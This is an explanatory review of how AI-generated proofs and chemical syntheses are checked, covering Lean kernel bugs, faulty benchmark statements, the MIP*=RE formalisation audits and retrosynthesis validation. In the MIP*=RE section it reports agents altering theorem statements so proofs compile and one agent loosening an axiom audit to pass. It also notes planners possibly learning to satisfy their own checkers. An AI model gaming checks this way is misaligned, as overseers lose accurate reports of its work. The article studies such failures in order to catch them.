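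The Arena's tests include proofs designed to expose known bugs, so a kernel with a perfect score may still have other bugs. The formal soundness proofs of con-leche and con-ron provide evidence beyond testing, but users still have to trust the compiler, the hardware and the code that runs the checks. Lean now ships with con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean.

Another defence is to make the kernel smaller. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post written in response to the Collatz episode, raises this issue in its title, though it acknowledges that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have also had soundness bugs. The 2026 faults support the concern, since several were in code for nested types, fast arithmetic or storing earlier results. These features make Lean more convenient or faster, but they also give the kernel more ways to fail. Removing them would make Lean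 less convenient or slower, and even with them the official kernel needs about 34 minutes to check Mathlib.

### Whether accepted theorems were affected

No accepted theorem is known to have depended on any of these bugs. The best evidence comes from rechecking existing proofs with the repaired software, because a proof that relied on a repaired bug should now fail. In the Arena's November results, the repaired official kernel accepted all of Mathlib, as did 24 other checkers, including nanoda and lean4lean. Two checkers rejected it, and the Arena counts those rejections as errors in the checkers.

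This result covers the current library. Proofs published elsewhere and checked only with an older kernel need to be rechecked separately, especially if an AI system wrote them and nobody reviewed the code. The November checks of the Riemann hypothesis proof came after the repairs and used several kernels, so the faults fixed over the summer could not explain their results.

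## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Even a kernel with no bugs certifies only the statement in the file. It has no access to the original problem, so it cannot detect a mistranslation by a person or a model.

### A faulty theorem with a two-line proof

One problem in FormalMath, a collection of 5,560 problems stated in Lean, concerns a sequence a₁, a₂, a₃, …. For every positive n, the terms whose positions divide n add up to 2ⁿ, and the task is to prove that n divides aₙ. Since a₁ = 2 and a₁ + a₂ = 4, a₂ is also 2. The same method gives a₃ = 6, a₄ = 12 and a₆ = 54, which is 6 × 9. A proof for every n needs an idea beyond this arithmetic. One is that aₙ counts the strings of n zeros and ones that are not a shorter string repeated. Rotating such a string produces n different ones, so they come in groups of n.

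The Lean version has a much shorter proof, which is the last two lines here.

```
theorem algebra_56552 (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (ha : ∀ n, ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) :
    ∀ n, n ∣ a n := by
  have h := ha 0
  simp at h
```

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out that this statement fails to exclude n = 0. Every number divides 0, so a complete list of the divisors of 0 would be infinite, and Mathlib defines the list as empty instead. For n = 0, the hypothesis therefore requires an empty sum, which is 0, to equal 2⁰, which is 1. No sequence satisfies this, so the hypothesis is contradictory and any conclusion follows from it. The same two lines would also prove that n divides aₙ + 1.

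The repair has to exclude 0 from both the hypothesis and the conclusion. Excluding it only from the hypothesis would turn a trivial theorem into a false one, because a₀ could then have any value, but the conclusion would still require 0 to divide a₀, which is true only if a₀ = 0.

### Other ways to state the wrong theorem

The table gives more examples from the same study.

| Fault | Intended statement | Lean version | Result |
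|---|---|---|---|
| Missing hypothesis | The midpoints of 997 different points include at least 1,991 different points | The 997 points may coincide | False |
| Missing condition on the answer | Every group of 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p | p can be any number, including 1 | Trivial |
| Contradictory hypotheses | N is the smallest period of a repeating word | No number below N is a period, not even 0 | Trivial |
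| Wrong kind of number | For t from 1 to 6, t² − 12t + 180 is 160 only at t = 2 | Subtraction stops at 0, so the value is always 180 | False |
| Wrong kind of division | The smallest n with 1/2 < n/9 is 5 | Division drops remainders, so 1/2 = 0 and the smallest n is 9 | False |
| Missing part | Prove an inequality and find when the two sides are equal | Prove the inequality | Easier |

Several of these faults come from Lean's conventions. A function in Lean must return a value for every input, so Mathlib assigns values where ordinary mathematics has none. Dividing by zero gives 0, the real square root of −1 is 0, and 2 − 3 is 0 in the natural numbers. These conventions are consistent and cause no problems if the statement includes the usual conditions, such as a nonzero denominator. Without those conditions, a formula that looks right can mean something other than what was intended.

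An error that makes a formal statement easier to prove is worse than one that makes it false, because the search then succeeds and the original problem is reported as solved when it isn't. An error that makes the statement false wastes some computing time, and may be exposed by a disproof.

The original problem can also be wrong. A problem in ProverBench, another collection, gives the solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. For n = 1 this gives x = 2, u = 1 and y = 5, which makes the left side of the equation 28 and the right side 40. A faithful translation of the printed problem would therefore be unprovable. The source had swapped x and u. With u + x√3 instead, n = 1 gives x = 1 and y = 4, and both sides are 16.

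### An audit of five benchmarks

Researchers compare theorem-proving models by counting how many problems from a fixed collection each model can prove in Lean. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited 13 versions of five such collections, including the originals and their revisions. They wrote 12 checkers that search Lean statements for common hazards. One checker, for example, tries to prove from the hypotheses that the denominator of each division is not zero, and issues a warning if it can't. Others look for a counterexample among small values or try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses.

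| Collection | Problems | Warnings | Machine-certified faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| FormalMath Lite | 425 | 213 | 6 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProofNet#, a corrected version | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| miniF2F, seven versions | 3,166 | 773 | 36 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 10,318 | 4,833 | 398 |

One statement can trigger several warnings, and many problems appear in more than one version, so the warning count is not an error rate. Some warnings are also false alarms; of the 55 ProverBench warnings that the team checked by hand, 42 were real. Half of the 398 certified faults are axioms in ProverBench files. An axiom lets a model cite a fact instead of proving it, which ruins the test but doesn't show that the fact is false. The checkers also miss many faults, because they can't detect when a well-formed statement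 is about the wrong thing.

To measure the effect on scores, the team corrected 20 unprovable statements from four collections. Two small proving models, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B, had solved none of the originals but solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. Unprovable statements lower scores because no model can solve them. In ProofNet, many faulty statements were too easy, and using the corrected version lowered the scores of the models tested. The two effects can partly cancel, so a plausible overall score doesn't show that the statements are sound. Papers also often fail to say which version of a collection they used, and the number of certified faults in miniF2F ranges from 0 to 13 depending on the version.

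### Erdős problems proved in the wrong form

The same faults matter more when the problem is open, because there is no known proof to compare with the new one. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Harmonic's Aristotle, working on its own, resolved Erdős problem 124 by proving a weaker version than Erdős had intended. The problem asks whether sums of distinct powers of certain numbers reach every large enough whole number. Aristotle's version was easier because it let the sums use the zeroth power, 1. Nobody noticed the difference until the unexpectedly simple proof appeared.

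Work on formalising Erdős problems exposed other mistakes. The Lean statement of problem 56 lacked a hypothesis, and that of problem 480 required m, rather than n, to be nonzero. An easy proof of a problem that experts have failed to solve is therefore a good reason to reread the statement. Some open problems do turn out to be easy, so such a proof doesn't establish that the statement is wrong, but checking takes little effort. Running a prover on a new statement and its negation before publication would catch many trivial and false versions.

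### The MIP* = RE audits

A further difficulty with long formalisations is that thousands of intermediate statements can change during the work. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) records these changes in unusual detail. MIP\* = RE is a 2020 theorem about a referee who questions two provers that can't communicate but share entangled quantum particles. It shows that the provers can convince the referee that a program halts whenever it does. The team formalised one essential part of the proof, which shows that provers who usually pass a certain test must be answering almost as if they had agreed on a polynomial in advance. A gap in an earlier version of this step had affected the original proof of MIP\* = RE and three other results.

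AI agents wrote all 126,367 lines of Lean in 63 days, under human supervision. When a proof was hard, they sometimes changed the statement instead, which the team calls statement drift. Three lemmas compiled despite this problem. The first was meant to take a quantum measurement and produce a simpler one close to it, but an early Lean version required only some simple measurement, and the agent supplied one on an unrelated one-dimensional space. The second was meant to prove that two formulas agree, but the agent had defined the first formula as the second. The third assumed the existence of the object it was meant to construct.

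Drift also made the number of unfinished proofs misleading. On 29 April only one explicit `sorry` remained, but 114 of the project's 283 target statements were still unsettled. Restoring the intended statements raised the number of gaps to ten, and the last one closed on 23 May.

The team responded with five checks in addition to mathematical review. Several used the project's blueprint, which links each claim in the original paper to its Lean counterpart.

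| Check | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis scanner | A hypothesis that shares most of its terms with the conclusion |
| Name scanner | Words such as "Assumptions" or "Package" in the Lean version of a result from the paper |
| Helper review | Auxiliary structures that no theorem builds or uses |
| Axiom audit | Unfinished proofs and extra axioms that a theorem relies on |
| Blueprint audit | Results marked as complete whose Lean versions contain warning terms |

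The team ran the final name scanner on old copies of the project. It flagged 63 statements in the copy from 6 May and none in copies from 11 May onward, the day the scanner came into use. But an agent could pass the scanner by choosing a different name, so the fall to zero is weak evidence by itself. Between May and mid-July, only seven of 4,113 runs of the automatic checks failed because of a fault in the work. Reviewers, many of them AI agents, had usually found the faults earlier. They flagged the measurement on the unrelated space within a day, but the project accepted it anyway. They took 29 days to flag the formula defined as its own answer.

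### The relaxed axiom check

On 20 May a theorem in the project relied on a lemma that still contained `sorry`, so the axiom audit failed. An agent assigned to fix the failure added the unfinished-proof axiom to the audit's lists of permitted axioms for two theorems. Another audit caught the change 14 minutes later. The team restored the lists and the missing lemma was properly proved, so the weakened check never reached the main copy of the project. Lu and colleagues record no other case of an agent loosening these lists. The instructions for AI reviewers were better protected than the lists, because the system always loaded them from a protected copy, so an agent couldn't change the rules for reviewing its own work.

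Even an axiom audit that hasn't been tampered with misses assumptions stated as hypotheses of a theorem. In the following code, `Goldbach` stands for the full statement of Goldbach's conjecture.

```
axiom assumed : Goldbach
theorem first : Goldbach := assumed
theorem second (h : Goldbach) : Goldbach := h
```

The list of axioms for `first` includes `assumed`, which shows that the proof depends on an unproved assumption. The list for `second` contains nothing unusual, because `second` is a fully proved theorem that if Goldbach's conjecture holds, then Goldbach's conjecture holds. The assumption is part of the statement, not of the proof, so only someone who compares the statement with the intended one will notice the problem.

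Conditional theorems are also a normal part of mathematics, so a checker can't ban them. In April the project itself had turned an unproved classical result into an explicit hypothesis, which made the dependence visible to readers but removed the result from the axiom list. The agent's edit in May was cruder, since moving the missing lemma into the theorem's hypotheses would have satisfied the axiom audit without changing the audit.

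### What the team read at the end

One of the original paper's authors compared the final theorem with the published one. That author and the team also read every definition the final theorem depends on, down to Lean's basic concepts. The team exported the theorem and these definitions to a single file that imports only Mathlib. Comparator confirms that the full library proves exactly this statement, so an outside reader can read this file and skip the rest of the 126,367 lines.

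The final formal statement deliberately differs from the published one. The paper's theorem requires a parameter k to be at least md, where m is the number of variables and d limits the polynomial's degree, but the proof needs k to be at least 400md. The printed condition also allows k = 0 when d = 0. The error bound has a factor of k², so it is then zero, and the theorem would falsely imply that even provers who sometimes fail the test agree perfectly with a constant polynomial. Formalizing the printed text exactly would therefore have been a mistake, and human supervisors had to decide whether to correct the paper or the Lean code.

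### Twelve statements instead of 249 pages

OpenAI's August release shows how much reading a good formalisation can save. The manuscript for its ten results has 249 pages. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), an accompanying file lists twelve main theorems with their Lean names, locations and axioms, so someone checking the translation can start with those. Quartz (2026) took the absence of `sorry` to mean that every step was fully verified. That is a fair description of the proofs, but the twelve formal statements could still differ from the results they are meant to express.

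A reader also has to check more than the twelve statements, because they depend on definitions. For example, one result is the existence of a non-sofic group, so the reader must check the Lean definition of "sofic" as well as the theorem that uses it. An error in a definition can change what a theorem means even when the theorem's own wording looks correct. This is still far less work than refereeing 249 pages, and it requires different skills, since the reader must know both the subject and Lean's conventions.

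The file lists the August statements as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI agents had compared them with the intended results. In its announcement, OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of the manuscripts and the formal proofs. This commits the company to fixing errors, but it doesn't show that a specialist has read the statements.

In the much larger October catalogue, by contrast, Kang and Kim found that the formalisation records gave their review status as unchecked, including the record for the theorem on zeros of the zeta function. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Xena later found that some of the code did not state the paper's main theorem.

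### Automated comparison and expert reading

Software such as comparator and the faster tool from Xin and colleagues can reliably compare two formal statements, but the statement the user supplies may itself be wrong. The organisers of Lean's leaderboard for AI formalisation therefore review each new problem statement before adding it, and comparator then checks the submitted solutions automatically.

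Comparing Lean code with ordinary mathematical prose takes judgement, and language models do it imperfectly. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave models 92 problems and asked about six kinds of fault in each. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.2 found 91 per cent of the known faults, but only 24 per cent of the faults it reported were real. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 87 and 30 per cent. Both models were much better at noticing missing conditions and wrong definitions than at noticing errors in the logic of a translation.

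The team chose problems with many known faults, so in a collection with fewer faults, an even larger share of the alarms would be false. These models date from 2025, and newer ones are probably better. At $7 to $14 for all 92 problems, even these were useful for deciding what an expert should read first. They were less useful for confirming that a statement was correct, because they missed about one fault in ten.

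Experts make mistakes too. The audit lists a ProofNet exercise as faulty because its Lean version omits the condition that the vector space V has finite dimension, which the study calls essential. The exercise asks for a subspace U that meets the null space of a linear map T only at zero and has the same image under T as V. Such a subspace also exists in infinite dimensions, by the axiom of choice, so the Lean theorem is true and more general than the original. The MIP* = RE work was also written by experts, who had not noticed the problem with its printed condition k ≥ md.

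Expert reading is still the stronger check on the final statement, because an expert can ask whether a theorem answers the question people care about and can notice when the question is wrong. Expert reading works best on a short statement built from definitions that many people already use. The Riemann hypothesis was an ideal case because its statement was already in Mathlib. Most new results are harder to check this way because they need new definitions that few people have read.

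Using a theorem in further work also tests its statement. The MIP* = RE team's lemma about measurements failed this test when the next step needed a measurement close to the original, which the lemma didn't supply. The finished theorem has since passed a much harder test, when Thomas Vidick built a complete formal proof of MIP* = RE on it.

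## Software checks on a planned chemical synthesis

Chemistry has no equivalent of Lean's kernel, because software can test parts of a planned synthesis but can't prove that a reaction will give the intended product in a flask. *Rachel* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison with theorem proving, and concludes that checks on structures and reactions narrow the choices without establishing that any of them works. Most planning software also handles molecules only as text and graphs, without calculating energies or running experiments.

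Chemists usually plan a synthesis by retrosynthesis. They start from the target molecule, choose a bond to break, and work out which simpler molecules could react to form the target. They repeat this for each simpler molecule until all the starting materials are ones they can buy. E. J. Corey formalized this method in the 1960s. A typical planning program has a single-step model, which proposes precursors for one molecule, and a search procedure, which chooses the proposals to pursue. In the newest systems, a language model makes many of these choices.

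### Molecules as text

Most planners write molecules in SMILES, a notation that represents each molecule as a line of characters. Ethanol is `CCO`, two carbons and an oxygen in a chain, with the hydrogens implied. An equals sign marks a double bond, parentheses mark a branch, and matching digits mark two atoms that bond to close a ring. Lower-case letters stand for atoms in aromatic rings such as benzene. Since `OCC` is also ethanol, software converts each string to a standard form before comparing molecules.

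The weakest check is whether a molecule's SMILES string parses. `CC(=O` fails because it has an unclosed parenthesis. The next check is on valence, the number of bonds an atom can form. `CC(C)(C)(C)C` parses, but it gives one carbon five bonds. RDKit, a widely used open-source toolkit, performs both checks almost instantly, and they catch mistakes that language models often make. But they also accept molecules too unstable to store, such as `C1#CC1`, a three-carbon ring containing a triple bond. They can also reject real compounds. Ammonia borane fails if someone draws an ordinary bond between its uncharged nitrogen and boron, because the nitrogen then has four bonds.

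### Counting atoms in the aspirin step

Chemists make aspirin from salicylic acid and acetic anhydride, with acetic acid as a by-product.

```
salicylic acid      O=C(O)c1ccccc1O          C7H6O3
acetic anhydride    CC(=O)OC(C)=O            C4H6O3
aspirin             CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O    C9H8O4
acetic acid         CC(=O)O                  C2H4O2

C7H6O3 + C4H6O3  →  C9H8O4 + C2H4O2
```

Each side has 11 carbons, 12 hydrogens and 6 oxygens, so the step balances. Salicylic acid has two OH groups, one directly on the ring and one in its acid group. The reaction replaces the hydrogen of the ring's OH with an acetyl group, CH₃CO. If a planner puts the acetyl on the acid group instead, the product is `CC(=O)OC(=O)c1ccccc1O`, a mixed anhydride, which is a different and less stable compound. Its formula is also C₉H₈O₄, because the acetyl group replaces one hydrogen either way. The equation therefore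 still balances, and counting atoms cannot distinguish the two products.

Real planners use an even weaker version of this check. Routes usually leave out by-products such as acetic acid, so a strict balance check would reject most sound steps. Many programs check only that the precursors contain enough atoms to make the product, which lets atoms disappear. *ReTRACE* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a condensation in a language model's route that should have kept all 19 carbons, but the drawn product had 18. The one-sided check passes this step because 19 carbons are enough to make 18. The check can also reject a sound reaction if the planner has left out a reagent, such as the source of a bromine atom.

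### Matching a known reaction

A reaction template is a pattern, extracted from recorded reactions, that describes the atoms around the changing bonds before and after the reaction. If a step matches a template, chemists have reported a similar change at least once. *SOLVENT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter planning model whose routes must pass such a check. In every step, the product and precursors must contain the patterns of a template from ASKCOS, an open-source planning system, and the precursors must supply enough atoms to form the product.

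The template determines whether this separates aspirin from the mixed anhydride. A template that attaches an acetyl to any OH group fits both products, while one that requires the oxygen to be bonded to an aromatic ring fits only aspirin. But chemists also make mixed anhydrides on purpose, so a large library probably has a template for them too. A check that accepts a match with any template would then accept both products.

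A template covers only a few atoms, so a step can match one even if another part of the molecule would react first. ChemCensor, a stricter program, also looks for precedents with similar functional groups nearby. Wang and colleagues ran it on Solvent routes that had passed the template check. On average, 60 per cent of the steps in a route had a precedent for the reaction itself, and 45 per cent had one with similar functional groups nearby. The missing precedents don't prove that those steps would fail, because a check based on precedent rejects any new type of reaction, even a sound one.

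### Predicting the product forwards

A forward model predicts the products of given reactants. In a round-trip check, a program gives the model the proposed precursors and tests whether the original molecule is among its top few predictions. Because the model ranks alternatives, this is the first check described here that could favour aspirin over the mixed anhydride.

Li and colleagues ran two forward models on routes for 58 targets planned by Rachel, an agent that uses GPT-5.5. Both models ranked the intended product among their top ten predictions for 57.4 per cent of the steps. The figure was only 71.7 per cent for the reference routes, which come from patents. Chemists had reported carrying out those reactions, so the models were presumably wrong to reject most of the remaining steps. One likely cause is that the models received no reaction conditions. Rachel's figure fell to 21.8 per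 cent for the 24 routes it completed to a set of harder targets. The check can't show how much of that fall comes from bad chemistry and how much from chemistry that the forward models predict poorly.

The test is much harder to pass when it applies to every step of a route. If each step had an independent 70 per cent chance of passing, a five-step route would pass only 16.8 per cent of the time. Solvent found routes to purchasable materials for 293 of 400 targets, but only about 9 per cent of the 400 had a route that passed the round trip at every step, even when a product anywhere in the top 20 counted as a pass. Wang and colleagues treat an unrecovered product as missing evidence, not as proof of failure. That seems right, because many patent reactions fail the same kind of test.

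### Ending in purchasable materials

The last common check is whether every starting material appears in a catalogue. It doesn't test the reactions, so a route that starts from salicylic acid and acetic anhydride passes whichever product the planner draws, because both are on sale. The check can also reject a practical route, because a material missing from one catalogue may be in another, and chemists prepare some reagents just before use. Li and colleagues allowed for such reagents by counting certain metal reagents as available if their ingredients were.

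A published "solved rate" often means little more than passing this check. *RETROAGENT* (Zhu, Gan and colleagues, July 2026) shows how a planner computes it. RetroAgent's software keeps a graph of molecules and reactions and applies three rules.

1. A molecule is solved if it is among 23 million catalogue compounds.
2. A reaction is solved if all its precursors are solved.
3. A molecule is also solved if any reaction that makes it is solved.

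A RetroAgent run succeeds when the target is solved, and the model is rewarded in training only then. Every reaction comes from a library of 381,302 patent templates, so each step automatically passes a template check. On 190 difficult targets, RetroAgent solved 53.3 per cent at the first attempt and 85.1 per cent with up to 500 calls to its single-step model. Zhu and colleagues report no separate audit of the chemistry. They did decline to use two single-step models from an earlier system because these may propose unrealistic reactions, which can raise the solved rate while making the routes worse.

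"Executable" has an even weaker meaning in *Representation Alignment as a Bottleneck in LLM-Based Retrosynthesis Planning* (Yoo, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Language models translated known routes into a planning language, and a conventional planner then ran the result. GPT-5.2 went from no successes to a 100 per cent success rate when it translated in stages. Success meant that the planner found a path through the reactions it was given, and no step tested whether those reactions work.

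### Solved rates against audited rates

Xie and colleagues measured the gap by applying the same audit to routes from several planners. The audit relies mainly on a language model to look for steps that make no chemical sense.

| Planner | Targets | Returned a route | Top route passed the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retro*, a search program from 2020 | 190 difficult molecules | 85.8% | 73.7% |
| Retro* | 30 recently approved drugs | 86.7% | 53.3% |
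| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 30 recently approved drugs | 100% | 30.0% |
| ReTRACE with Qwen3.8-27B | 40 of the 190 molecules | 87.5% | 27.5% |
| ReTRACE with GPT-6.2 Astra | 30 recently approved drugs | 100% | 96.7% |

The solved rate exceeds the rate of sound routes by 3 to 70 percentage points, so no standard correction can convert one into the other. Two planners that both return a route for every drug can differ threefold in how many of those routes pass the audit.

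A step that is sound on paper can still fail in the lab. An unprotected group may react before the intended one, a bulky molecule may react too slowly, or an intermediate may decompose before the chemist can purify it. None of the checks so far predicts a yield, and losses compound from step to step. Seven steps that each give a 67 per cent yield leave about 6 per cent of the material.

### Checks that guide the search

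Rachel, released in September, checks a step before adding it to the route. Its validation gate tests whether the atoms balance, the template applies, the molecule's framework changes only where it should, and the functional groups are compatible. A serious fault blocks the step, while lesser faults produce warnings that GPT-5.5 can accept, in some cases only after recording a reason.

After planning, Li and colleagues froze the routes and looked up every starting material in PubChem, a public database of compounds. They counted a route as complete only if each starting material had both a compound record and a vendor. By this standard, Rachel completed 111 of 120 routes to benchmark targets and 24 of 25 routes to harder targets.

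The gate contributed little to this result by itself. Li and colleagues replaced GPT-5.5's decisions with three simple rules, such as always taking the highest-scoring candidate. About 70 per cent of the candidates tried under these rules passed the gate, but only 6 to 15 of the 120 routes were complete. GPT-5.5 did better when verdicts came with an explanation. Given only a pass or fail for each step, it completed 18 of the 25 harder routes instead of 24, though this comparison rests on one run per target. Nobody has synthesised any of Rachel's targets by its routes, and no human expert has reviewed the harder routes.

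Solvent, from October, proposes a complete route and then uses a program to check which starting materials are in stock. One of its targets was a urea, a molecule with two nitrogen-bearing halves joined through a carbonyl group. The first plan needed two starting materials, neither in stock. The second needed three, one of which was in stock. Solvent then broke both halves into simpler pieces. The resulting plan needed six, all in stock. The program's output includes a warning that availability "is not a correctness check".

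Wang and colleagues altered these replies for 500 targets to test whether Solvent uses them. Success in this test means passing the atom, template and stock checks together.

| Reply about stock | Routes in stock | Routes passing every check |
|---|---|---|
| True | 80.4% | 68.2% |
| Right number available, assigned to the wrong molecules | 43.8% | 39.0% |
| Withheld | 19.2% | 17.6% |

Solvent clearly depends on accurate replies. But its training also rewarded routes for passing these checks, so a high score on them is weaker evidence of good chemistry than it would be for a model not trained on them. On the 400 targets that Wang and colleagues gave to every model, Solvent passed on 63.3 per cent, ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash at 58.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 56.5. On the round-trip test, which was not used in training, Solvent came last of the three, with 9.0 per cent against 15.8 for Gemini and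 14.4 for Claude. One would expect this pattern if Solvent had partly learned to satisfy its checker, but it could also mean that Solvent's routes are longer or use reactions that the forward model handles badly.

### How ReTRACE audits a route

ReTRACE, also from October, gives a language model five single-step models, a stock lookup and a program that scores whole routes for feasibility, cost and environmental impact. The finished routes then go through a separate audit.

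```
RDKit parses every molecule and confirms that some step makes the target
if either test fails: the route fails
RDKit notes any change in carbon count or ring size
for each step, in a separate call:
    Claude Opus 5 passes or fails the step and gives a reason
if every step passes: the route passes
otherwise:
    in a fresh context, Claude Opus 5 argues as strongly as it can
    that real chemistry could achieve the failed steps
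    if the defence succeeds: the route passes
    if it does not: the route fails
```

Audit@k is the percentage of targets for which at least one of the k highest-scoring routes passes. Targets without a route count as failures. ReTRACE with GPT-6.2 Astra had an Audit@1 of 97.9 per cent on the 190 difficult molecules and 99.3 per cent on 141 molecules from recent medicinal-chemistry papers.

The defence stage protects only against wrong rejections, because a bad step that passes the first reading is never read again. Wrong passes are a bigger problem at larger values of k, so Audit@1 is the safer figure. If the audit wrongly passed 5 per cent of bad routes, and its errors were independent, a set of ten bad routes would have a 40 per cent chance of containing at least one that passed.

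A researcher trained in synthetic chemistry reviewed 59 of the routes, which covered six targets and 274 steps. The researcher agreed with the audit on 57 routes and 267 steps. Of the other two routes, the audit was stricter than the researcher on one and more lenient on the other. The agreement is good support for the audit, but it is probably somewhat inflated because the researcher could see the audit's verdict and reasons. One reviewer and six targets also can't show how the audit performs on unusual chemistry.

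The audit rejected 497 of the 1,250 routes that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed for the 190 molecules. Xie and colleagues sorted the rejected routes by type of error.

| Error | Share of rejected routes |
|---|---|
| The product has the wrong connections, position or ring size | 34.8% |
| No known mechanism links the reactants to the product | 32.8% |
| Carbon atoms appear or vanish | 22.9% |
| The reagent cannot cause the change | 9.5% |

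The largest group contains errors like the misplaced acetyl in the aspirin step. In one, an oxygen bonds to the carbon next to the correct one, which gives a six-membered ring instead of a seven-membered one but leaves the molecular formula unchanged.

Xie and colleagues also used the audit to select training data for an open model, ReTRACE-27B. On 40 targets kept out of training, Audit@1 rose from 11 to 23. The number of chemically impossible steps fell from 27 to 7, but invented changes to the carbon skeleton fell only from 14 to 12. Since the same audit chose the training examples and graded the results, some of the gain may come from learning to pass this particular audit. Independent chemists could determine how much by grading the results themselves.

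### Two syntheses after expert revision

Xie and colleagues tried two ReTRACE routes in the laboratory, for compounds they call C1 and C2. Chemists first reviewed both routes and were free to change them.

The planned route to C1, which contains the chemotherapy drug doxorubicin, had a problem similar to the one in the aspirin example. One step was meant to attach a phosphate group to an OH on a ring, but the molecule also had a free acid group that could react instead. The chemists blocked the acid with a protecting group, which they removed later. They also moved a Suzuki coupling, a palladium-catalysed reaction that joins two carbon fragments, from late in the route to the first step because they expected the bulky late-stage molecule to react poorly. The revised main sequence had seven steps, each with a yield between 52 and 89 per cent, and an overall yield of about 6 per cent.

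The route to C2, which contains the leukaemia drug dasatinib, needed smaller changes. The chemists kept the reaction types and most of their order, but protected a nitrogen atom and chose a different sugar reagent. The overall yield was about 29 per cent. The chemists confirmed the final structures of both compounds by nuclear magnetic resonance and mass spectrometry.

The syntheses show that ReTRACE's plans were good starting points for experts. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they don't give a success rate for its unedited routes. Two targets would also be too few to estimate one. Nobody ran the original routes, so it isn't known whether the problems the chemists foresaw would have made those routes fail. The changes to C1 concerned selectivity and yield, which counting atoms or looking up suppliers can't assess.

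### Shared training data and missing failures

A second check helps most when its errors are independent of the first one's, but many reaction models, including at least three of ReTRACE's five single-step models, were trained on the same US patents. One of these, RXNGraphormer, also has a version that predicts a reaction's products from its reactants, and that version was trained on patent reactions too. Li and colleagues used it as one of two models to test Rachel's steps.

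Suppose many patent records leave out the reagent that supplies a carbon atom. A proposer trained on them can learn to leave it out too, and a forward model can learn to add the atom anyway. The step then passes the round-trip check even though it could not work as written. Counting atoms would catch this error, because the count doesn't depend on the patents, but it would miss a group that the records consistently place in the wrong position.

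Agreement between models is still useful evidence. In ReTRACE's audited routes, 28.6 per cent of steps proposed by only one single-step model failed the audit, compared with 1.8 per cent of those proposed by two models and 0.2 per cent of those proposed by three or more. Part of this difference must come from familiar reactions, which several models are likely to propose and which usually work. The figures are less informative about unusual steps, where models trained on the same records could make the same mistake.

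Data on failed reactions would help feasibility classifiers most, because they need examples of both workable and unworkable steps, but patents and papers rarely report failures. Developers often generate the unworkable examples by computer, assuming that a product nobody has reported does not form. This mislabels workable reactions that nobody has tried. Sparse data can also lead a classifier to wrongly reject ordinary chemistry. ReTRACE's feasibility classifier gave a score near zero to a textbook removal of a Boc group, one of the most common protecting groups for nitrogen. Xie and colleagues attribute such scores to steps outside the classifier's training data.

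They responded by having a language model review the low scores, which it could raise but not lower. It raised the scores of 23.1 per cent of the steps for the medicinal-chemistry molecules. Top routes containing a raised score passed the audit about as often as the others (70.3 per cent against 74.5), so the corrections don't seem to have let in many bad steps. But this compares one language model's judgement with another's. Running C1's original route alongside the revised one would have shown whether each route worked.

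## Quantum-chemical calculation as a check on a reaction

Quantum-chemical software uses physics to predict which of salicylic acid's two OH groups will react with acetic anhydride. It estimates how much energy the molecules need to react at each position, and the reaction that needs less should be faster. Counting atoms cannot show which group will react, and a forward model's prediction is based only on the reactions it was trained on. The quantum-chemical calculation doesn't need a precedent, so chemists can use it on reactions nobody has tried.

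AI agents can now run quantum-chemical calculations from a request in ordinary language. But a calculation can finish even if it was set up incorrectly, and a correct set-up can still give a result that disagrees with experiment. Software can confirm that a calculation finished and detect some faults in the set-up, but only a measurement can confirm the prediction.

### Energies, barriers and density functional theory

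The energy of a group of atoms depends on their positions. A stable molecule sits at a minimum, where any small movement of the atoms raises the energy. In a reaction, the atoms move from one minimum to another, and the highest point on the easiest path between them is the transition state. The barrier is the energy of the transition state minus that of the reactants.

Suppose the energy were a function of only two coordinates, E(x, y) = (x² − 1)² + y². It has minima of energy 0 at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The transition state between them is at (0, 0), where the energy is 1, so the barrier is 1. From there, moving along x in either direction lowers the energy, while moving along y raises it.

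For real molecules, most of the work is calculating the energy of the electrons. The Schrödinger equation determines this energy, but solving it exactly is impractical for all but the smallest systems because every electron affects all the others. Density functional theory (DFT) works with the electron density, which is the amount of electron charge at each point in space. The density fixes the energy exactly in principle, but nobody knows the exact formula for one part of the energy, so chemists choose among many approximations, called functionals.

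They also choose a basis set, a collection of simple functions from which the software builds the electrons' distribution. Larger sets are usually more accurate but slower. For small molecules, a method called CCSD(T) is usually more accurate than DFT, but it takes roughly 128 times as long when the molecule doubles in size.

### Checks on a transition state

*El Agente Quntur* (Pérez-Sánchez, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that studied how methyl isocyanide (CH₃NC) turns into acetonitrile (CH₃CN). Software can test such a result in several ways.

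| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Energy convergence | Further refinement of the electron distribution barely changes the energy |
| Geometry convergence | The forces on the atoms are close to zero |
| Frequencies of a stable structure | None is imaginary |
| Frequencies of a transition state | Exactly one is imaginary |
| Reaction path | Going downhill from the transition state leads to the reactants one way and the products the other |

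The frequency of a vibration is proportional to √(k/m), where m is a mass and k is the curvature of the energy along the vibration. If the energy falls when the atoms move in either direction along it, k is negative and the frequency is imaginary. In the two-coordinate example, the curvatures at the transition state are −4 along x and 2 along y, so one frequency is imaginary. At each minimum the curvatures are 8 and 2, so both frequencies are real.

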